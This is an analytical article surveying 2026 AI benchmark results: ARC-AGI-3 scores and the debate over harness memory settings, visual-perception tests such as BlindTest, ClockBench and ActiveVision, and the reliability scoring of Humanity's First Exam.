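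In one game, ar25, a blue shape and an orange shape move as mirror images of each other. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares how two models handled it. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the mirror rule by the fifth frame and cleared the first level in 24 actions. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, took 136 actions and never stated the rule. In another game, Opus 4.8 cleared three levels, then used about 490 actions on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted one another.

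Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are hidden, harder, and deliberately unlike the public ones. The foundation uses 55 of these to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its contest.

To choose the games, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test center in San Francisco, where they tried 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two in ten people finished each one, though many games had six or more successful players.

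### Scoring by number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because a system that understands a game shouldn't have to try everything. For each level, the foundation sets the baseline, *h*, at the median number of actions among people who completed it. It first used the second-best person's count, and estimated the effect of the change at about half a percentage point. If an AI needs *a* actions, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. When the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. To save money, testers stop a run once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

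Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI clears only the first two levels, using twice as many actions as people do. It gets 25% on levels that carry 3/15 of the total weight, so its score for the game is 5%. A player who clears the first four levels perfectly and fails the last gets 67%.

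This gives mediocre players very low scores, and scores rise steeply once a player gets good. An AI that finishes every level at half of human efficiency scores 25%, and one at 90% of human efficiency scores 81%.

It also lowers people's scores. A score of 100% means finishing everything about as efficiently as the median successful player, which most of the people tested did not do. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the foundation's game records that the average tester scored 48%. That is the closest thing to an ordinary human baseline, and it is less than half the 100% that most reports use.

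### From under 1% to about 80%

These are scores on the semi-private games with the *standard harness*, the foundation's own software, which gives every model the same simple interface.

| When | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
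| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The last figure is from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the year's contest, gives 81.2% for the same model and harness.

The standard harness changed during this period. At launch, the prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, which was meant as a hint to take notes. OpenAI's and Google's models replied with only the name of an action, so they carried no notes forward. On June 1 ARC Prize announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to write down information for later turns. It did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000.

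The March scores for GPT-5.4 (0.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.4%) may therefore be a little too low. But the new prompt can't explain much of the overall rise, because Claude models had been writing notes all along and also scored below 1% until June. All scores from Opus 4.8 onward came after the change.

Spending also rose. In June the foundation described $10,000 as its limit for testing a model, but GPT-6 Astra's runs on the standard harness cost between $26,000 and $50,000 each. Spending more doesn't by itself produce a high score (Astra's best standard run was also its cheapest), but a strict $10,000 limit would have cut all of these runs short.

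### The dispute over memory

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the standard harness understated its models' abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, but it scored 7.8% on games that people learn in a few minutes.

A game can take hundreds of actions, and the harness prompts the model for each one separately. Before each action, the model reasons privately, then sends a short reply. The standard harness kept the replies but discarded the private reasoning. In Noqta's example, the model could see that it had moved the purple block, but not the hypothesis behind the move. So it had to work the game out again on every turn.

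The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see no more than about 42 frames. It lost its earliest experiments first, and it had often learned what the controls did from those.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation so that the model can build on it. *Compaction* has the model summarize a conversation that has grown too long and continue from the summary, instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, these settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

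The foundation replied that it used a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder also described a disagreement over whether the harness had used an older interface for OpenAI's models, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the test conditions differed slightly between providers.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways, using what it calls a *provider adapter* to apply OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

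| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning mattered a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. The likely explanation is that Astra could work out nearly all the games, and that most of its extra reasoning under the standard harness went into recovering things it had already figured out. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster, and used half as many tokens on the games Astra solved both ways.

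In the bottom row, Astra used no private reasoning, yet it did twice as well on the standard harness as it did with a little. It may have done its thinking in the visible reply instead, which the harness keeps. The same row suggests that retained reasoning can't fully explain the adapter's effect, since there should be little private reasoning to retain at that setting. Compaction presumably accounts for much of the effect.

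### Should the 99.9% count?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra's score used the adapter. That criticism is right, but the title goes too far. On the standard harness alone, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings, Sol got only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. The settings helped both models, but they do not explain the whole gap between them.

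There are better arguments for preferring the lower score. The standard harness gives a model everything it needs to solve a game, as long as it takes good notes, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with that. Choosing what to write down is arguably part of the skill. The shared interface also allows comparisons between companies, whereas each company designs its own adapter. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

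On the other side, the people in San Francisco could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and a test of how far machines are behind people is fairest when both can do this. The two settings are also general features that OpenAI's customers use for all kinds of work, and they contain no information about the games. The foundation itself had predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' products.

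That makes them very different from a harness built for these particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% this way, while Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on the same public games with the standard harness. This is impressive, but part of the credit belongs to the people who designed the method. They also reran the low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result. The foundation has also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

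So the 99.9% score is good evidence that AI could play unfamiliar games of this kind in September 2026, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. ARC Prize now reports both, with labels. Faisal reports that the adapter also raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 49.8% to 97.5%, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with it.

The choice of harness matters less if the human baseline is OpenAI's estimate of 48%, because Astra scored higher than that with either harness, even though it played the harder games.

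### Fewer actions than people

Before the launch, the foundation expected the number of actions to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that solved a game would probably need much more trial and error. But ARC Prize found that Astra, at maximum effort and with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who finished the level.

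In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation, close to algebra, for the positions of objects, the rules and the planned moves. In one game it recorded a plan as a short list of which colored mechanisms to extend, retract or shorten, and in what order.

The comparison does favor the model in one respect, because only actions in the game count and the model can think for as long as its budget allows before each one. The people had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved, so they had a reason to try things quickly. They were also much cheaper. The foundation paid them about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game ($18,817 for 55 games).

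### The 2026 contest and a fourth version

All of these scores come from large commercial models that run in data centers. The foundation's yearly contest instead requires systems to work offline, with tight limits on computation, on puzzles that outsiders never see. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% and announced that 2026 would be the last year for that test.

The 2025 winner, a team from the chipmaker Nvidia, scored 24.03%. It trained a small language model on artificially generated puzzles, then trained it further on each test puzzle's examples, for about 20 cents per puzzle. In the results released on December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25%, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

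Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning, meaning work with explicit rules, and to systems that adapt to each puzzle while solving it. The second approach builds on what the 2025 winner did. A model didn't have to be large to get a respectable result. One with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winning score on the private leaderboard.

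Some of the commercial models' success on ARC-AGI-2 could in principle have come from leaked puzzles, since the semi-private set passes through the companies' servers. The private set used to test offline contest systems is not exposed in this way. A contest system could still have practiced on huge numbers of similar puzzles, so the offline result shows that machines have mastered puzzles of this type but is weaker evidence of how they would do on a new type.

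Contest entries are further behind on the games. Tufa Labs, an AI research company, won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that test is still unclaimed. Alexis Fox, one of the researchers behind the Duke harness, shared first prize for a research paper with co-authors. Their method gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code, which is another way to address the memory problem OpenAI had complained about.

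The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test invention, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. Most people can solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in half a minute, but the average person failed more than a third of ARC-AGI-2, and coming up with a new idea is hard for nearly everyone. Unless the designers find a kind of invention that ordinary people do easily, the fourth test may no longer measure what people find easy and machines find hard.

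## Seeing: counting, tracing and searching in images

Language models receive ARC puzzles as numbers, so they don't have to find shapes in a picture. But to count overlapping circles, read a clock or follow one rope through a tangle, a model has to work out from the image exactly where things are. Models that do well at mathematics and coding have been surprisingly bad at this.

### How an image becomes tokens

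A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Its *vision encoder*, a separate neural network, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes the patch and its surroundings. Another component converts these lists into tokens that the language model can process alongside the question. Patches are often 14 pixels wide, so an image 448 pixels on a side has 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them. Many models merge each block of four patches, which leaves 256 tokens for the image.

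That is plenty for recognizing a dog, because much of the picture is evidence of a dog. Judging precise positions is harder. In one of the tests below, the gap between two circles can be less than 3 pixels, about a fifth of a patch. The token for that patch has to record the gap, and the language model has to pick it out from everything else the token records. Overlap is also difficult, because a patch where two circles cross contains two arcs, and nothing inside the patch shows which arc belongs to which circle. To follow a long line, the model has to link dozens of patches in the right order and choose the correct path at every crossing.

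The encoder also usually processes the image before taking the question into account, which is called late fusion. Someone who wants to know whether two circles touch will look at the place where they come closest, but a late-fusion encoder treats that place like any other. The language model can give more weight to some image tokens as it reasons, but it can't get a sharper view of one region unless its harness lets it crop and enlarge the image.

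### BlindTest: circles, lines and grids

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested four leading models on simple drawings. They took the idea for their test, BlindTest, from eye exams. GPT-4o already did very well on real eye charts, which show separate symbols with space around them, so BlindTest puts shapes close together or on top of each other. These are the scores of two of the models:

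| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count the crossings of two lines (0, 1 or 2) | 33.3% | 41.6% | 75.4% |
| Say whether two circles overlap or touch | 50.0% | 75.9% | 90.8% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.8% | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.0% | 41.3% | 66.5% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.0% | 20.2% | 77.7% |
| Count nested squares | 25.0% | 55.8% | 92.1% |
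| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6% | 39.6% | 74.3% |
| Count the paths between two subway stations | 33.3% | 53.2% | 58.2% |
| Average | 24.0% | 50.2% | 77.8% |

The four models averaged 58.1%. The paper compares this with an expected human score of 100%, which was not measured but is probably about right for drawings this simple.

The models had trouble when shapes were close together. They could read a word and recognize a red circle separately, but could still name the wrong letter when the circle was drawn around one of the word's letters. With more space between the shapes, some models scored nearly 100%, and Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose by 63 points. Reasoning at length didn't help, as the best reasoning model scored 71.6%, about the same as an ordinary model's 72.8%.

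The encoders of two small open models did capture these details, although Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had suspected they might not, because encoders train mostly on natural photographs. The researchers trained a simple classifier to answer the questions about two circles and crossing lines from the encoder output alone, and it was right at least 99.47% of the time. The language model had failed to turn that information into a correct answer.

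By early 2026 BlindTest was close to saturation. The model card *Qwen3.5 27B* lists three of Alibaba's models with scores between 96.7% and 97.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 85.5%. The three models did about equally well despite ranging from 27 to 122 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain their success. The same models scored only 8% to 10% on ZeroBench, a much harder set of questions about images.

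### Clocks and children's puzzles

Alek Safar released ClockBench in September 2025. It has four questions about each of 180 clocks, which come in 36 designs, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The first question is whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, what time it shows. The other three involve adding or subtracting time, turning one hand by some angle, and converting to another time zone. Five people scored 89.1%, while the best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%.

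Seven months later the gap was about 40 points. GPT-5.4 scored 50.6% and humans scored 90.1%, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026).

More reasoning did not help models read clocks better, at least in 2025. On the leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, the standard version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons at length scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, three times the score of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. The comparison is rough because these versions also differ in their training. On SimpleBench, by contrast, DeepSeek's reasoning models did far better than the model they were built on.

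*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of visual skills that children have before they know much language. It reported in January that the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was about 20% behind six-year-olds. The model scored 49.7%, according to Wizwand's *Multimodal Reasoning on BabyVision (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results. In July the model card *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, listed 90.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores would put both models well ahead of the six-year-olds, but the models could write and run Python code during the test and the children could not.

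Using Python also doubled Claude Fable 5's score on ZeroBench, from 23% to 46%. These figures are pass@5, which counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts is right, so the model would score lower on a single attempt. In Moonshot's earlier model card, *Kimi-K2.5*, from January, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 tied for the best score without tools, at 9%. If Moonshot counted single attempts then, part of the rise since January comes from the change of measure.

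### ActiveVision

In July 2026 researchers at the University of Southern California introduced the ActiveVision test in *An Exam for Active Observers*. People still scored far higher than AI models. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

The test has 17 tasks with five images each, 85 in all. A program first draws a diagram for which it knows the answer. The image generator GPT-image-2 then repaints the diagram as a realistic photograph while keeping everything in place. Tangled curves become ropes on driftwood, and a chain of arrows becomes stones with footprints between them. (The repainting could have spoiled some of the answers, but the people's scores suggest that this rarely happened.)

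The researchers wanted tasks that nobody could solve from a description of the image. If a model can summarize a picture as "six red circles at the top left", it can reason from that sentence without going back to the picture. But twenty dots scattered at random form 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction. No short sentence can record them all, so the solver has to keep returning to the image.

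The tasks fall into three kinds. In scanning tasks, the solver counts things spread over the whole image, such as separate patches of grassland or closed loops of rope. In tracing tasks, the solver follows a path and reports what it passes or where it ends. In comparing tasks, the solver finds copies of a shape, or differences between two panels.

| Kind of task | Images | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
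| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning | 25 | 95% | 3 right | 2 right |
| Tracing | 25 | 100% | 1 right | 0 right |
| Comparing | 35 | 94% | 5 right | 1 right |

The ranking of the models means little, because the difference between nine right answers and three could be chance. But all six models tested clearly did poorly, with none getting more than nine right. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. With its reasoning turned off, it got two images right, the same number as when it received the questions without any images. Turning its reasoning up to the maximum added seven correct answers and cost nearly a hundred times as much per image.

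The errors show that strict scoring was not the main reason models scored badly, even though a count of 11 when the answer is 12 earns nothing, and neither does a list with one mistake. On three tasks that require listing what lies along a path, models usually went wrong within the first step or two, and in 18 runs no model completed a single path. When counting, they missed a larger share of the items when there were more of them. On two of the comparing tasks, GPT-5.5 at medium or higher effort nearly always answered that the panels were the same, so it missed every real difference and never reported a false one.

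### Letting models crop images and run code

ActiveVision's makers also gave three coding agents the images and let them write their own image-processing programs. Scores rose a great deal:

| Model | Reasoning only | As a coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

Code was most useful for comparing shapes, where an agent can cut out the template and measure how well it matches each candidate. Tracing stayed hard. Fable 5 got 10 of the 25 tracing images right, Opus 4.8 got 3 and GPT-5.5 got 1. None of them ever counted the tangled loops correctly.

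GPT-5.5 miscounted the enclosed regions in a picture of a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network drawn without crossings, the number of enclosed regions is the number of strands minus the number of beads, plus one. GPT-5.5 used this formula, but its program confused some strands and beads with the cracks between the stones. It counted 67 strands and 56 beads, which gives 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the answer was 10. In a maze task, Claude's program treated a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route through it. Claude looked at the drawing, reported that the route never crossed a hedge, and submitted it.

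The agents were also slow and expensive. They took 12 to 15 minutes per image and cost between $2.74 and $7.63 each time, while people took 34 seconds on average.

### Why do models fail at this?

ActiveVision attributes the models' failures to a lack of *active observation*, the human habit of looking again to check a guess. On this account, the models take in the image once and then reason from that first impression. That would explain why more reasoning barely helped, since it can't correct what the models missed when they took in the image.

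When following a path, though, models went wrong almost immediately, when they had looked at very little. If they had trouble only with looking again, they should have followed the path correctly for a while and then got lost. The coding agents did look again, making between 18 and 26 image-viewing calls per item on average, but still got half or more of the items wrong. Their individual looks must have been poor as well. ActiveVision has no control questions that use the same photographs but can be answered at a glance, so its results can't separate a failure to look again from the difficulty with exact positions that BlindTest had already found.

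The classifier experiment with BlindTest is good evidence that the encoder keeps the details of simple drawings. It is weaker evidence about photographs of tangled rope, and a classifier trained on one question has an easier task than a model that must answer any question. Moonshot's models suggest that the encoder's size, at least, is not what limits their performance. Their encoder had about 400 million parameters in both January and July 2026. In July, the whole model had 2.8 trillion and was roughly level with the best American models on most vision tests.

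The remaining candidate explanation is training data. Photographs on the web come with captions about what is in them, but hardly anyone writes down which strand of a rope passes over which. This fits the BlindTest result, in which the encoder had the information but the language model hadn't learned to use it. It also fits the pattern of improvement, since models have mastered BlindTest's drawings but still fail at most of ZeroBench. Simply adding more images won't solve the problem, and what models learn from them presumably matters more than their number. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, found that for a fixed amount of training material, models did better when images made up a smaller share of it and were mixed in from early on.

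If this is right, developers can train on newly generated images with known answers, as they can with ARC puzzles, and ActiveVision should not stay hard for long. If scores rose quickly on its 17 tasks but not on other kinds of tracing and counting, that would mean models had learned the tasks and not the general skill. If scores stayed low even after such training, the case that models lack the ability to look again would be much stronger.

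### Newer models

The ActiveVision scores are from before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not include ActiveVision, BabyVision or ZeroBench in Astra's launch results, but it reported large gains on two tests that depend on exact position. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where a model has to find a particular control in a screenshot of professional software, Astra scored 92.7% without tools, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.9%. On transcribing the printed music of string quartets, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect transcription. Position matters in this test because a note on a line has a different pitch from one in the space just above it. OpenAI may have trained Astra on sheet music, in which case the gain is weaker evidence that its vision improved in general.

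Astra was still far from perfect at detecting objects in real-world images. It scored 65.0% in tests by Roboflow (2026), a company that makes computer-vision tools, ranking fourth of 51 models. Failures of visual perception also caused most of the mistakes that leading models made on Humanity's First Exam in November.

### Has this family of tasks lasted longer than others?

Individual tests of seeing have not stayed hard for especially long. The best BlindTest score rose from 78% to 97% in about a year and a half. ClockBench scores nearly quadrupled in seven months, and BabyVision scores rose from 50% to 90% in six months, with the help of code. SimpleBench scores rose from 42% to the human baseline in about two years.

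The gap between people and AI on visual tasks as a whole has lasted better than the gap on any one test, because researchers have kept finding new tasks where it is wide. In June 2026 Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the best models could not solve a year earlier. It still rated their geometric reasoning as about equal to young children's, and suggested that better results might require a new design. ActiveVision appeared a month later with a gap of 85.5 points. In 2025 The Decoder had raised the same possibility about reading clocks, calling it an open question whether scaling up existing methods would be enough. The best score then rose by 37 points without any publicly known change of design.

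The new tasks are also harder for people than the old ones. Anyone can see at a glance whether two circles overlap, but an ActiveVision image takes about half a minute of careful looking. ARC-AGI-2 also took people longer than the first ARC test. Seeing still looks hard for machines partly because researchers now test them on harder visual tasks.

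## Answering simple questions correctly every time: Humanity's First Exam

A model that reads a clock correctly today may misread the same clock tomorrow, because language models choose their words partly at random. An average score doesn't show whether a model is slightly unreliable on all tasks or very unreliable on a few. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers released on November 24, 2026, asks each question several times, along with close variants of it. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions.

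### Writing the questions

Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts showing new models making silly mistakes. They added items from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams, and sorted the resulting 500 prompts into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects and simple arithmetic.

They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each testing one skill. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense or perception, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. Five models also answered each question four times in May or June 2026, and a question qualified only if at least one of those answers was wrong. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

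This produced 321 seed questions, but the finished exam has only 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all, and covers 20 of the 23 skills. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

One example shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. The other, mentioned earlier, asks for the colors of the letters in a neon sign. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue, and a response with even one wrong color is marked incorrect.

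Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the questions include images and the other 228 are text only. Some of the text questions require the model to manipulate symbols by a rule while ignoring the symbols' meaning, or to follow an instruction that conflicts with how it usually answers. Only four of the exam's question families cover common-sense and physical reasoning, which is a large part of SimpleBench.

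### Able to do it, or sure to do it

There are two common ways to score repeated attempts. *Pass@k* gives credit if at least one of k attempts is right, while *pass^k* gives credit only if all k are right. Kelly and colleagues took the second from 2024 work by Yao and colleagues, and extended both to families:

| Measure | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- |
| pass@1 | Answer a question correctly on a single attempt |
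| pass@4 | Answer a question correctly at least once in four attempts |
| pass^4 | Answer a question correctly on all four attempts |
| Family pass@4 | Solve a family at least once |
| Family pass^4 | Answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers |

The choice of measure can make the same model look excellent or poor. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting a question right on each independent attempt (its pass@1). Its chance of getting at least one of four attempts right (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1^4 = 99.99%, and its chance of getting all four right (pass^4) is 0.9^4 = 65.6%. Pass@4 is a reasonable measure if somebody can check the answers and keep a correct one, as with a computer-checked proof, but pass^4 is more relevant if nobody is checking.

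Faisal reports that each model answered every question six times, without web search or code. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six answers is to take all 15 possible sets of four and find the share with no mistakes. A model that is right five times out of six has no mistakes in 5 of the 15 sets, so it gets one third of the credit for that question. The exam's scores seem to be averages of this kind, since the top score of 92.4% would otherwise mean that a model had passed 125.7 families.

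### The results

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires at least one of four answers to be correct, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires all four to be correct.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on the family measure, behind Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, although it had the highest score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness that month. The weakest model scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a score like Astra's has a margin of error of four or five points either way from chance alone, so small differences in rank mean little.

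Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. They present it as the gap between what a model can do and what it does consistently. It ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 points.

The upper end of that range is less informative than it looks, because a high family pass@4 is easy to get. The model that scored 18.6% on family pass^4 still scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4. A model that can't count the mugs, but can see that there are three, four or five, could guess at random and have an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. If one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, it has 16 attempts and a 99.8% chance. So a near-perfect family pass@4 doesn't show that a model has the skill, and some of the gap between the two scores may reflect inability rather than unreliability.

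### Random slips or particular weak spots?

The top five models' errors do not seem to be independent. A model must give 16 right answers to get a family right. If it were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 0.97^16 = 61.4% of families right, about 24 points below the top five's average of 85.8%. Even a model that was right 98% of the time would get only 72.4%, and the lowest of the top five scored 80.5%.

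The errors are concentrated in particular families. At 97% accuracy, a model averages 0.48 mistakes in each family's 16 answers. If only 14.2% of families contain a mistake, they must have about 3.4 mistakes each (0.48 ÷ 0.142). Independent errors would have affected 38.6% of families, with about 1.2 mistakes in each. Astra's errors are even more concentrated, at about 4.6 per failed family, in the equivalent of roughly 10 of the 136 families.

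The family score can't show how mistakes are distributed within a family. A model might get one of the four questions wrong every time, or it might sometimes get each of the four wrong. Users could correct occasional mistakes by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but if the model is usually wrong about a question, this would make it wrong more consistently.

Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could still fail most multi-step tasks, because small error rates compound. At 97% per step, the chance of finishing without an error falls below half at 23 steps. This estimate is fair for a job made up of many different kinds of step, but too pessimistic for a job that repeats one kind, such as reading the same type of label 23 times. Because the model's errors are concentrated on a few kinds of label, it will usually finish such a job without a mistake, but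 will make many mistakes when the job uses one of those kinds.

### Mostly a problem with pictures

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Mistakes about position, direction or the path of a line made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. BlindTest and ActiveVision test for the same kinds of mistakes.

The share is so high partly because 58% of the questions have images, but models were also about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it had an image. Extra reasoning helps less with images than with text, so developers can't expect to fix most of the remaining errors by having models think for longer.

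Tools might help more. Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single answers without tools so that the scores would reflect the model and not its harness, but many products let a model crop images or run code. Such tools greatly improved scores on ActiveVision, so people who use these products may see fewer mistakes than the exam suggests.

### How consistent are people?

Kelly and colleagues describe the questions as elementary tasks "that a majority of humans can complete". Faisal reports that at least three of four independent human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

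By that measure, AI was already ahead of people when the exam came out. Astra scored 97.8% on a single attempt, seven points above the raters' average of 90.8%. As with ARC-AGI-2, people get a perfect score only as a group, here because the exam includes only seeds that a majority of the raters answered correctly. If the 90.8% covers only those seeds, more than a third of them had a wrong answer from one of the four raters.

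The raters' score is a human pass@1, so comparing people with models on the exam's main measure would require a human family pass^4. If people's errors were independent, raters with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time. People's errors are probably concentrated too, which would raise that figure, but it could not exceed 90.8%, because nobody can get all 16 answers right more often than they get an average one right. Astra's 92.4% is slightly above that limit.

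This comparison assumes that the variations are about as hard as the seeds and the raters were trying as hard as someone would at work. Some of their mistakes may have come from haste, and a careful person who checked each answer would surely do better. Measuring human consistency would also be difficult, because people remember their earlier answers, while a model starts afresh on each attempt. A fair test would need to space the attempts days or weeks apart.

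Even so, the evidence doesn't suggest that ordinary people would get every question right every time. The better argument for demanding perfect consistency from AI is practical. A company that runs a model millions of times without supervision may need a lower error rate than it would accept from one employee, particularly if every copy of the model makes the same mistake.

### Objections to the exam

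Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, raises the objection that easy questions are a narrow slice of what people ask chatbots to do, so a high score reveals little about how a model would handle messy research or a long coding task. Rojas replies that a model that can't reliably solve simple problems is unlikely to be trusted with complicated ones. But people already trust these models with complicated problems, often with good results. Kelly and colleagues begin by noting that models that help prove theorems can fail at trivial tasks. If ability is that uneven, a high or low score on easy questions is a poor guide to performance on hard ones. The exam is more useful as a guide to performance on simple work like its own questions, such as counting stock in a photograph.

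Astra gets about one question in 45 wrong on a single attempt. The same article overstates the problem by saying that one in thirteen easy questions "still trips up" the best model. That figure is the share of question families the model fails, and passing a family takes 16 right answers.

Rojas also notes that scores change with the amount of computation a model uses for each answer, so rankings could shift as companies adjust their settings. The choice of panel may also have affected the rankings. Only one of its five models was OpenAI's, and models from the same company often share weaknesses, so the selection may have produced more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's newer models. OpenAI's models took the first two places and may well be the most reliable, but a panel with equal numbers from each company would have given stronger evidence of that.

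### How quickly did the questions become easy?

Every seed had produced a wrong answer in May or June, and by November the best models were getting 96% to 98% of the questions right. This doesn't show that AI went from failing these questions to nearly mastering them in about five months, because the selection rule was too weak.

A seed qualified if at least one of the panel's 20 answers was wrong, and that answer could have come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. If all five models had been 97% reliable on a question, with independent errors, it would have had a 46% chance of qualifying (1 − 0.97^20). Some seeds were therefore probably easy for the best models from the start and qualified because of one chance error. The rule also applied only to the seeds, which make up a quarter of the exam. Measuring how quickly the questions became easier would require comparing the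 panel's scores on the finished exam with those of newer models.

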